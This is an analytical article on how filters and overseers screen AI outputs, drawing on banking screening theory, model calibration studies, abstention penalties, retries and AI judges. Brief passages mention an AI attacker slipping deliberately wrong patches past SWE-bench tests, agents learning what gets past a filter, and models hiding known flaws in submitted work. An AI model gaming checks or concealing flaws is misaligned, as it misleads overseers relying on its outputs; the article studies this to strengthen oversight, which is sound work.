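Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw. If 5% of the loans would otherwise have defaulted, halving that rate to 2.5% means that the managers approved 40% of the bad loans (the false-accept rate) and about 82% of the good ones. This is a weak filter by the standards of the patch example, but it could still halve defaults because it came on top of the earlier screening. The calculation assumes that review worked only by rejecting loans, but officers may also have prepared applications more carefully when they expected someone to check them.

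Separate evidence suggests that loan officers are more honest when they expect to be checked. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a bank that regularly moved its loan officers to different borrowers. Officers who expected a colleague to take over a borrower reported more bad news, and reported more accurately, because admitting a problem hurt their careers less than having a successor expose it.

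### Rejected applicants who try other lenders

An independent second filter raises accepted quality if outputs must pass both filters, but lowers it if they can pass either one. In the patch example, requiring outputs to pass two 90%/20% filters with independent errors raises accepted quality from 82% to 95%. If rejected agents can instead take their outputs to another overseer with a similar filter, accepted quality falls from 82% to 73%.

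*Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) describes this problem in banking. Banks in the model use imperfect, independent tests, and an applicant needs to pass only one of them to get a loan. As the number of banks grows, more applicants pass at least one test, and the average borrower becomes less creditworthy. The table applies this reasoning to 100 patches, half of them good.

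| Filters available | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Accepted quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| 2 | 49.5 | 18 | 73% |
| 3 | 49.95 | 24.4 | 67% |
| 10 | 50 | 44.6 | 53% |

The first filter rejects 5 good outputs and 40 bad ones, so only 11% of the outputs that go on to the second filter are good. The second filter accepts 4.5 of the good ones and 8 of the bad ones, which leaves only 0.5 good outputs for any later filter to find. Shopping around therefore recovers most of the good work that the first filter wrongly rejected, but it also lets through almost two bad outputs for each good one.

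Overseers don't necessarily share the damage equally. If every agent tries the same overseer first, 82% of what that overseer accepts is still good, compared with only 36% of what the second overseer accepts. This gives overseers a reason to compete to be first. Broecker shows that if all banks charge the same interest rate, any one of them can improve the quality of its borrowers by charging slightly less.

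Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, looked for this effect in US data from 1986 to 1995. New banks should be especially vulnerable, because everyone the existing banks have rejected can apply to them. In their first year, new banks wrote off a smaller share of their lending than established banks, but in their third to sixth years they wrote off roughly twice as large a share. Established banks also wrote off more of their lending in cities with more banks, though the difference was small. Going from five banks to six was associated with an increase of about 0.03 percentage points in the write-off rate, which averaged about 1%.

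Both results could have causes other than shopping. New banks might lend badly because they are inexperienced, although US regulators required them to hire experienced managers. Banks in crowded markets might lower their standards to win business. The difference between types of loan more strongly suggests shopping. The number of banks mattered for business loans but had no clear effect on consumer loans, where banks relied on the same credit bureaus and so were more likely to reject the same people.

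### Shared filters and records of rejection

If every bank used the same test, an applicant who failed it at one bank would fail it at all of them, so shopping among lenders would be pointless. Shaffer calculates that with 20 banks, a shared test that is right only 53% of the time leads to the same rate of loan losses as separate tests that are right 90% of the time. But if overseers of AI agents share a filter, they will all reject any good output that it gets wrong, and an operator that learns to game the filter can get bad work past all of them.

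Overseers could keep separate filters but share their rejections. *Should lenders be able to observe who recently accessed a credit report?* (Eccles and Siciliani, 2022) analyzes whether credit registers should record loan requests that lenders turned down. It points out that a rejection is especially informative when the lender is better at screening. In the patch example, an overseer who knew that another filter had already rejected a patch would put the chance that it was good at 11%, or 36% if it then passed the overseer's own filter. The overseer might reasonably refuse it without checking it. But a register would also make each wrongful rejection more harmful, so agents with good work might avoid strict filters because a rejection would stay on their record permanently.

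A submission cost also limits shopping. Shaffer notes that applicants eventually give up because applying takes time and money, and because repeated rejections make them less hopeful. If filters are independent, each new overseer has a 20% chance of accepting a bad patch, however many have rejected it. With a reward of $10 for acceptance, each attempt is therefore worth $2 on average. An agent that pays less than $2 per submission will keep submitting until an overseer accepts the patch or there are no overseers left to try.

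### How AI outputs differ from loans

The loan officers in Berg and colleagues' study changed only the description of the borrower, so extra trials could not make a loan safer. An AI agent can change the patch itself, so a retry improves the work if the test failed because of a real fault and the agent fixes it. This makes the number of attempts a much less reliable warning sign for patches than for loans. An overseer would need to know whether later versions fixed the fault or only passed the test, and finding out would take experiments on AI outputs.

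Retries also took loan officers more effort than they would take an agent. The officers had to enter new figures by hand and ran fewer than two trials on average, even with a bonus at stake. An agent may be able to make hundreds of attempts for very little money, so retries could weaken a filter on AI outputs much more than the lending data suggest.

Shopping, however, may be less of a problem. Many banks can lend to the same person, but a patch that fixes a fault in one program is usually useless to anyone else. An article, a job application or a general-purpose program has many more possible takers. Even then, the fall from 82% to 73% assumes that the filters make independent errors. Overseers who use the same public tests or the same AI model as a reviewer tend to miss the same faults, so an output that one of them rejects is less likely to get past the next.

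Lenders also learn which of the loans they made were bad, because they see whether borrowers repay. The studies of loan officers could therefore measure bad decisions within a year or two. A fault in accepted code may stay hidden for much longer, or cause damage that nobody traces back to the patch. This makes it harder for an overseer to penalize bad accepted work and to notice that its filter has stopped working.

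## Tests of AI models: whether they know their output is bad and hold it back

An AI model's choices can sort good outputs from bad ones only if the model can tell them apart and acts on that knowledge. Researchers have tested the first condition by asking models how likely they are to succeed, and the second by giving them a chance to decline.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match its results, so that it completes about 70% of the tasks it gives itself a 70% chance of completing. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the tasks it completes than to the ones it fails, even if all the probabilities are too high.

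Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77% on average. These averages show very poor calibration, but they don't show discrimination, which is whether an agent gives higher estimates when it succeeds than when it fails. If an agent reported 77% every time, its estimates would be useless for sorting its outputs. An agent that reported 90% on every task it completed and 73% on every task it failed would also average about 77%, but its operator could separate the successes from the failures perfectly by submitting only outputs rated above 80%.

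A model that decides for itself what to submit also needs to be well calibrated. Suppose the filter from the patch example accepts 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, the reward for acceptance is 10, and each submission costs 5. An agent that thinks each of its outputs has a 77% chance of being good expects to gain about 2.4 per submission. If only 22% are good, it loses about 1.5 per submission on average, but it still submits everything because it expects a gain. It would hold its outputs back only if the submission cost exceeded about 7.4.

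### Short questions and long tasks

On short factual questions, models can detect some of their own errors. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. When the models had to answer every question, they averaged about 47% correct. Moon then showed each model its own answer in a new conversation, asked whether it was correct, and adjusted the resulting probabilities using questions with known answers. Of the answers that scored above 50%, 71% were correct, and of those that scored above 75%, 82% were correct. But when Moon asked the models to state their confidence as a number, they nearly always gave one close to 100%.

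Part of this overconfidence comes from training. In all four model families, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9 percentage points during the stage that trains a model toward preferred answers. Accuracy and the models' ability to rank their answers hardly changed, so this stage mostly inflated the models' confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a similar result for GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

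Agents that carry out long tasks are overconfident too. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models, before they took any action, to estimate their chance of completing tasks in a computer terminal. GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, overestimating its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

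Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they would complete, except among Claude models. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks, and models trained to reason at length did no better than others.

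Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' estimates of success made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review of the finished work, though the difference was not always statistically significant. This is surprising because an agent should know more about a patch after writing it. One possible reason is that the misunderstanding that causes a fault also makes the faulty solution look right. Telling the agent to look for bugs, rather than simply to assess its work, produced the best calibration.

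These studies used different models and tasks, so they can't show exactly how much harder self-assessment is on long tasks. But they suggest that an agent that has just finished a patch may have less private information about it than the used-car seller has about the car.

### When an answer is worth giving

Even a model that knows its chance of being right needs a reason to hold back. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns an average of

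*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when *p* is above *t*.

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% sure earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 by answering. At 70%, it loses 0.2, and at exactly 75% it breaks even. (The paper lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

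With no penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing adds 4 right answers and 36 wrong ones, which raises its score from 60 to 64. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the same guesses would lower its score to −44. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a patch passes a set of tests.

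A filter that does not penalize the agent for rejected outputs has the same scoring. An accepted output earns the reward, and a rejected one earns the same as one the agent never submitted. If submitting also requires no fee or effort and the agent has no outside option, it should submit everything that has any chance of passing. It should submit even outputs it knows are bad, because the filter will accept some of them. Getting better at recognizing its bad outputs would therefore not change what it submits.

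If each rejection instead carries a penalty of *k* times the reward, submitting is worthwhile only when the chance of passing is above *k*/(1 + *k*). Cursor's illustrative penalty is a third of its reward, which gives the 25% threshold worked out earlier. Under the 90%/20% filter, an output that the agent knows is bad has a 20% chance of passing, so the penalty must be more than a quarter of the reward to deter the agent from submitting it. A penalty of three times the reward would require a 75% chance of passing, so the output would have to be about 79% likely to be good.

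### Guessing rates in AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures how often they guess when they don't know a fact. Its AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. Another AI model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct.

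In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

The rate leaves out correct answers, so it doesn't show how many answers in total were wrong. The table gives estimates of this for three models, based on their published accuracy, guessing rates and net scores (right answers minus wrong ones). It also shows what each model would have scored for the same answers under Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 3.

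| Model | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of answers that were right | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 79% | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 93% | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 96% | 42 |

Opus ranks first if wrong answers carry no penalty, and last by a wide margin if each one loses 3 points. Carbon guesses more often than Argon but also answers more questions correctly, and it scores higher than Argon under both scoring rules.

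A low guessing rate doesn't prove that a model can tell which of its answers are right. Suppose a model would get 60% of the questions right if it answered them all, but it declines half of them at random. Out of 100 questions, it gives 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones and declines 50, so its guessing rate is 20/70, or 29%. If it answered everything, its rate would be 100%. Declining at random makes the model look much more cautious, but 60% of the answers it gives are right in both cases.

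Random refusals can't explain Argon's results, however. It answered about half of the questions and got 96% of those right. If it had chosen them at random, it could have got about 96% of the whole test right, but the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, got only 68%. Argon must have been choosing questions it was likely to get right.

It may have done so by recognizing which questions are hard for everyone. Moon found some evidence of this when training a small model, OLMo 3, to abstain. Its choices about when to abstain were no better than those of a version trained on another model's record of right and wrong answers, so OLMo 3 seemed to have learned which questions were difficult in general. An overseer may also be able to recognize hard questions, in which case the model has no private information.

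A model that guesses often may still be able to recognize which of its answers are likely to be wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been confident in its wrong answers, or it may have doubted them and answered anyway because training rewarded guessing. To tell which, researchers would need to measure its confidence in each answer and test whether it declines to answer more often when errors are penalized more heavily.

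The results may also be weak evidence about code. In the article that launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that trying something that might not work can be useful in programming, whereas a model should never make up a fact. A bad patch does little harm if the tests catch it, but it can do a lot of harm if it passes.

### Whether models respond to penalties

Stating a penalty in the instructions sometimes makes leading models more cautious, but not cautious enough. Moon describes a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models declined more questions as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than if they had declined every question, so fewer than three quarters of their answers at the 75% threshold were right.

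*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) compared models' decisions to answer or abstain with the best policy given their stated confidence. As the penalty for wrong answers rose, the models hardly adjusted. They kept answering when they should have abstained, and their average scores became strongly negative. Their calibration stayed about the same, so the failure was in how they used their confidence.

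Barkan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. When models in their tests decided whether to take on tasks where failure was costly, the decisions were roughly rational given the models' estimates of their chances of success. The models did badly because those estimates were too optimistic. The difference may come from how researchers pose the choice. Moon cites earlier work in which models made better decisions when choosing whether to answer was separate from answering. This explanation would also fit Malenfant's text game, where the only task was to weigh payoffs and GPT-5.6 Sol responded sharply to the size of a fee.

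Moon's experiment shows that a model can abstain often without following the threshold it is given. The instructions told models to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the 12 small models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made models abstain slightly less. An overseer who tried only one threshold could easily have concluded that the penalty was working.

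Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct and asked them whether to give it. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46 but barely changed how often it abstained on its own answers. All the models in Moon's study were far smaller than today's leading ones, so the results are best read as a warning about measurement.

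### Training with penalties

Penalties have more effect when they are part of training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models on logic puzzles with different penalties for wrong answers. In one example, a model trained without a penalty never abstained and was wrong 48% of the time. With a penalty of 1, it abstained 70% of the time and was wrong 8% of the time. Right answers also fell, from about 52% to 22%, so the model was holding back right answers as well as wrong ones. But among the puzzles it did answer, the share it got right rose from 52% to about 74%.

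In another example, the model trained without a penalty was wrong 94% of the time, although it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the puzzle was getting tangled. After training with the penalty, it was wrong 9% of the time and right 42% of the time. The first model had apparently detected signs that it was failing, but its training gave it no incentive to act on them.

Models can fail to apply such training to new thresholds or instructions. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer only above a stated threshold, using examples at 50% and 90%. On new questions, it answered 31% of the time at the 50% threshold but only 17% at an easier threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose. But when asked to reply in only a few words, both versions answered more than 90% of the questions at the 75% threshold, where they had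 answered very few without that request.

Showing models their earlier failures can also help without retraining. When Barkan and colleagues did this within a single conversation, some models became less overconfident and made much better decisions, while others did not. An agent that sees which of its patches a filter rejected might improve similarly, though it could also learn what gets past the filter. A model that recognizes a flaw may hide it and submit the output anyway, and tests of abstention are not designed to detect this.

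### Applying the threshold outside the model

Even if a model doesn't follow the threshold itself, an operator who has to pay for rejected outputs can ask it how likely each output is to be good, adjust the estimates using past results, and submit only the outputs whose adjusted estimates meet the threshold.

Moon tried this with the small models' answers. At a threshold of 50%, the rule gave answers to 46% of questions, and 71% of those answers were right. When the models used the "I abstain" line instead, they answered only 7% of questions, and 82% of those answers were right. The outside rule scored higher because it gave many more answers, though a smaller share were right. At a threshold of 75%, the two methods did not clearly differ.

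The operator needs some checked outputs to adjust the estimates, though perhaps not many. For OLMo 3 at the 75% threshold, the rule did worse than declining everything when the operator used 100 checked answers. With 200, it did slightly better than declining everything, and using 2,540 improved it only a little more.

The checked outputs also have to resemble the new ones. When Moon adjusted the estimates using general trivia questions and applied them to a different set, the model answered 29% of the questions under the rule at the 75% threshold and again did worse than if it had declined everything. An operator who adjusted an agent's estimates using small bug fixes, and kept them when the agent moved on to larger changes, could likewise submit too many bad patches while believing that the rule was keeping them out.

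## Tests of filters on AI outputs: false accepts and repeated attempts

An operator that misjudges its patches can send a filter too many bad ones, but accepted outputs can also get worse without anyone choosing what to submit, if an agent retries after each rejection. The agent finishes the easy tasks in an attempt or two, which leaves the hard ones. Most attempts at those are wrong, and each wrong attempt is another chance for the filter to accept a bad output.

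### A formula for retries

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the effect of retries. Take a single task, and let *g* be the chance that an attempt at it is correct. As before, the filter accepts correct attempts at rate *t* and wrong ones at rate *f*, so the chance that it accepts any given attempt is

*s* = *gt* + (1 − *g*)*f*

If the agent makes up to *N* independent attempts and stops at the first acceptance, the chance that it ends up with a correct, accepted output is

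(*gt*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

The second part is the chance that the filter accepts at least one of the *N* attempts. The first part, *gt*/*s*, is the chance that an accepted attempt is correct. As *N* grows, the second part approaches 1, so the chance of success can never rise above *gt*/*s*, however many attempts the agent makes. (Iyengar's version makes all *N* attempts and picks an accepted one at random, which gives the same probability.)

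For a single task, retries make an acceptance more likely but don't change the chance that an accepted output is correct. When tasks differ in difficulty, retries lower the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Suppose an agent has 50 easy tasks, where 80% of its attempts are correct, and 50 hard ones, where 5% are. The filter accepts 95% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones.

| Attempts allowed per task | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Accepted quality | Quality of those accepted on the last attempt |
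|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4 | 5.8 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 50.8 | 10.0 | 83% | 71% |
| 3 | 54.4 | 13.6 | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 57.6 | 19.2 | 75% | 35% |
| 10 | 61.8 | 27.5 | 69% | 33% |
| No limit | 65.4 | 34.6 | 65% | 33% |

The first round leaves 11 easy tasks and 43 hard ones without an accepted output, so about four fifths of the second attempts are on hard tasks. With no limit on attempts, the filter eventually accepts an output for every task. Of the accepted outputs, 49 are correct and 1 is wrong on the easy tasks, while 17 are correct and 33 are wrong on the hard tasks.

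The agent has no private information and submits everything, so this only resembles adverse selection. The pool gets worse with each round, as it does for a bank whose applicants have already been turned down elsewhere. An overseer who saw accepted quality fall from 87.5% to 65% might suspect that operators had become careless, but checking first attempts separately would show no decline in their quality.

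*Precision* measured on first attempts can also mislead. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) notes that with unlimited retries, the probability that the accepted solution is correct equals the precision. This holds for each task taken alone but can fail across a mix of tasks. In the example, an overseer who measured 87.5% precision on a mixed batch of first attempts would expect the same from unlimited retries, but the actual figure would be 22 points lower.

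### When another attempt is worth it

Retries increase the number of correct outputs, from about 40 to 65 in the example, so an overseer may want them despite the fall in quality, depending on how much harm a wrong output does. A second attempt at each rejected task adds 10.4 correct outputs and 4.3 wrong ones. If we ignore the resources it uses, this second attempt is worthwhile as long as a wrong output does less than 2.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

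A third attempt adds about as many wrong outputs as correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong output is no greater than the benefit of a correct one. Later attempts add nearly two wrong outputs for each correct one, so unlimited retries make sense only if the harm is less than half the benefit. That might be true of suggestions that a programmer will read anyway, but probably not of code that goes straight into a payment system. If the harm is more than seven times the benefit, the overseer shouldn't use even the first attempts.

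### Late acceptances in real data

Real tasks vary in difficulty at least as much as those in the example. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, gets a typical problem from the MATH benchmark right 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from open-source projects, 26 of the 500 bug reports were not solved by any of the 175 agent systems in a public collection of results. If a filter keeps receiving attempts at tasks like these, almost everything it accepts will be wrong.

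In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), Rao, Yu and colleagues had human experts recheck math answers that an automatic checker had accepted. The experts found that 28% of answers accepted on the second attempt were wrong, as were 35% of those accepted on the third or fourth and 49% of those accepted on the fifth to eighth. Two AI judges also found that error rates rose with the number of attempts, but their estimates were much lower, at 12% to 24% for one judge and 7% to 13% for the other. An overseer who relied on either judge to audit the checker would have missed at least half of the errors.

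The extra attempts also did little for training. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. When they used pairs from two attempts per problem, the trained model averaged 21.7 on five math benchmarks. Allowing 16 attempts gave them three times as many pairs, but the model averaged 20.7. The difference is small, but the larger dataset was no better and took about five times as long to process.

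### Weak models with many attempts

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by trying repeatedly. They used two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Each exercise comes with a few tests, which served as the filter. They then checked which accepted programs were correct using much more thorough tests that other researchers had written for the same exercises. Most models wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval exercise.

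Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the thorough ones. Many of these models could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited retries. One faulty program was meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

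Stroebl and colleagues then gave each accepted program a value of 1 if it was correct and a penalty if it was wrong. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computation was free. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

They explain the low limits with a model much like the example above. They estimated that 58% of the HumanEval exercises were easy for Llama 3.1 8B, with 87% of its attempts correct, and the rest were hard, with 13% correct. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply that about 84% of accepted programs are correct on first attempts and 72% with unlimited retries. The best limit varied between models. Accepted programs from Llama 3.1 70B got worse quickly as attempts increased, while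 those from the Code Llama models did so only gradually, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

The models and exercises are now old, so the specific limits are of little use for today's agents. The explanation should still apply to any agent that faces some tasks it can rarely do.

### Stronger models and subtler mistakes

One model can have a higher false-accept rate than another and still have higher quality among its accepted outputs. Iyengar found that the HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are probably subtler than those of a weak model, whose wrong programs often fail in obvious ways.

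Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. Iyengar presents the rise from 1.5% for the weak model to 31% for the strong one as a replication of their work, but those figures are the share of wrong programs that were accepted, not the share of accepted programs that were wrong. Both results can be true, because the strong model's mistakes pass far more often but it can make far fewer of them. For example, if 10% of the weak model's programs and 90% of the strong model's are correct, and the tests accept every correct program, then about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

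An overseer whose agents switch to a stronger model could therefore overestimate the improvement. The filter in the patch example accepts 90% of good patches and 20% of bad ones. If the new model raises the share of good patches from 50% to 80% but also raises the false-accept rate from 20% to 60%, the share of accepted patches that are good rises only from 82% to 86%. An overseer who still assumed the old false-accept rate would expect 95%.

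*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors by automatic checkers. In one of them, a checker without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

If a filter accepts a larger model's wrong answers more often than a smaller model's, the overseer may be able to correct for this by adjusting the cut-off, provided the filter gives a score. Iyengar tested 19 scoring models on answers from a large and a small version of Llama. With the same cut-off for both versions, 16 of the 19 accepted the large version's wrong answers more often. When he set a separate cut-off for each version, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. A set of tests that only passes or fails each output can't be adjusted this way.

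### Error rates of current filters

The table gives error rates for several kinds of filter, from Gupta and Joshi's review and Iyengar's data. The last column shows what accepted quality would be if half the outputs were correct. The studies used different sets of answers, so the table can't show which filter is best.

| Filter | True-accept rate | False-accept rate | Accepted quality if half are correct |
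|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that compare an answer with an answer key (math) | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| An AI judge (math) | 84% | 34% | 71% |
| Average of eight AI judges (math) | 93% | 51% | 65% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a scoring model (artificially corrupted answers) | 61% | 2% | 97% |

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, often because of formatting. For example, one might reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. AI judges more often accept wrong answers, though one model, AceMath-7B-RM, was too strict.

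Tests for code are usually too lenient. Gupta and Joshi report that the original MBPP tests accepted 15% of the programs that more thorough tests rejected, although only about half of those programs proved to be wrong on closer inspection. Tests written by an AI can also reject correct code. In one study, 62% of AI-written replacement tests were defective and rejected a patch known to be correct.

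The rates also hold only if nobody is trying to beat the filter. In one study, an AI attacker got deliberately wrong patches past the SWE-bench Verified tests on 18% of sampled tasks with a single attempt per task, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts.

### Stricter filters when agents can retry

Retries make a filter's false rejections less harmful, because a good agent can try again. Suppose the overseer in the retry example switches to a stricter filter that accepts 60% of correct attempts and 2% of wrong ones. With one attempt per task, it accepts about 26 correct outputs instead of 40. With unlimited attempts, it accepts 80 correct outputs and 20 wrong ones, compared with 65 and 35 under the looser filter.

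Iyengar found a similar pattern with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. When the agent had one attempt, an AI filter lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct patches and the agent could not try again. The agent fixed the most bugs with no filter when it had one attempt, a lenient filter when it had two, and a stricter one when it had four or more. This measure counts only bugs fixed, so an overseer harmed by wrong patches might want the filter even for a single attempt.

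False rejections still matter if a retry replaces the first answer. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 were correct, and the model answered those questions again. The retries fixed 58 of the wrong answers (12%) but made 50 of the correct ones wrong (75%), for a net gain of 8. At those rates, retrying helps only if at least 86% of the flagged answers are wrong, and 88% of this detector's were. Keeping both answers and using further evidence to choose between them gained 15.

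### Panels of AI judges

An overseer who doesn't trust one AI judge could ask several and go with the majority. If nine judges each accepted 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would accept 99.9% of correct outputs and 2% of wrong ones. If the judges all made the same errors, the vote would be no better than a single judge.

AI judges make many of the same errors. Iyengar analyzed eight judges' verdicts on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. Replacing a single vote with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers (a factor of 1.026) and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers (a factor of 1.052).

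Iyengar proves that extra votes lower the ceiling on a task exactly when they increase wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. This happened on 61% of the MATH-500 problems. The overall harm was slight because gains on other problems roughly offset the losses, but the overseer would have gained nothing overall from using nine votes.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same judges did much better as a group. Nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly increased the acceptance of correct ones. With 64 attempts per question, the share of questions that ended with a correct answer rose by 4.8 percentage points. An overseer can't tell in advance which of these cases applies, so it needs to test the panel on outputs whose quality it already knows.

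Adding judges is unlikely to solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent judges. Cleverer ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Another study had more success with a method that accounts for errors that judges share.

### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed

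Human reviewers reject many patches that pass tests. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about half of them. The five models that wrote the patches date from mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). As of November 16, 2026, METR's *Notes* list no repeat of the study with newer models.

The tests produced far more false accepts than false rejections. METR also showed the maintainers 31 patches, covering 27 bug reports, that had failed the tests. The maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those reports. People had already screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that were too strict, so the tests in other benchmarks may well reject valid patches more often.

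The gap between success rates measured by the tests and by the maintainers varied between projects. After allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR found that the tests gave rates 18 percentage points higher for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. An overseer who measured a filter's accuracy on one project could be badly wrong about its accuracy on another.

METR also estimated the length of the tasks that each model could complete half of the time, measured by how long they would take a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant getting the maintainers' approval. The gap is large, although the estimates are rough because the benchmark contains few long tasks.

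Some patches were rejected only for style, so the study doesn't show that half of them were broken. The maintainers also rejected some human patches that they considered nearly acceptable. They rated 85% of the human patches as at least four fifths of the way to acceptable. Even when METR counted every patch that met this lower standard as a success, the models' scores were only about half their test scores.

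If the agents had retried until the tests passed, the extra patches would have come mostly from the harder bugs, and the maintainers would probably have rejected a larger share of them. The agents might have done better if they had been able to read the maintainers' comments, as they can in live projects, where merge rates reflect several rounds of review.

### Limiting retries

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts per task. In the retry example, a limit of two attempts results in about 15 fewer correct outputs and 25 fewer wrong ones than unlimited retries.

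A limit on retries can also produce more correct work with the same budget. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that keeps working on each task until it succeeds with one that tries every task once before returning to the failures. In the retry example, 100 attempts at fresh tasks give 40 correct outputs and 6 wrong ones. An agent that retries each task until the filter accepts an output needs about four attempts per task on average, so the same 100 attempts give 16 correct outputs and 8 wrong ones.

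Meir and colleagues prove that moving on to a new task after every attempt is the best policy when attempts are independent and the agent can't tell in advance which tasks are hard. This holds for any filter that accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports, a coding agent that moved on needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts to fix the same number of bugs. The advantage shrinks once the agent runs out of new tasks. If it keeps returning to the failed ones until the filter accepts an output for each, the quality of accepted outputs in the example also falls to 65%.

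The overseer therefore needs another plan for tasks that reach the limit. In the example, 37 of the 39 tasks left after two attempts are hard. Meir and colleagues suggest passing unsolved problems to a larger model. A different model of similar strength may not help much, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar calculated that splitting attempts between Llama-3-8B and another small model, Gemma-7B, would raise success on MATH by 5 points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

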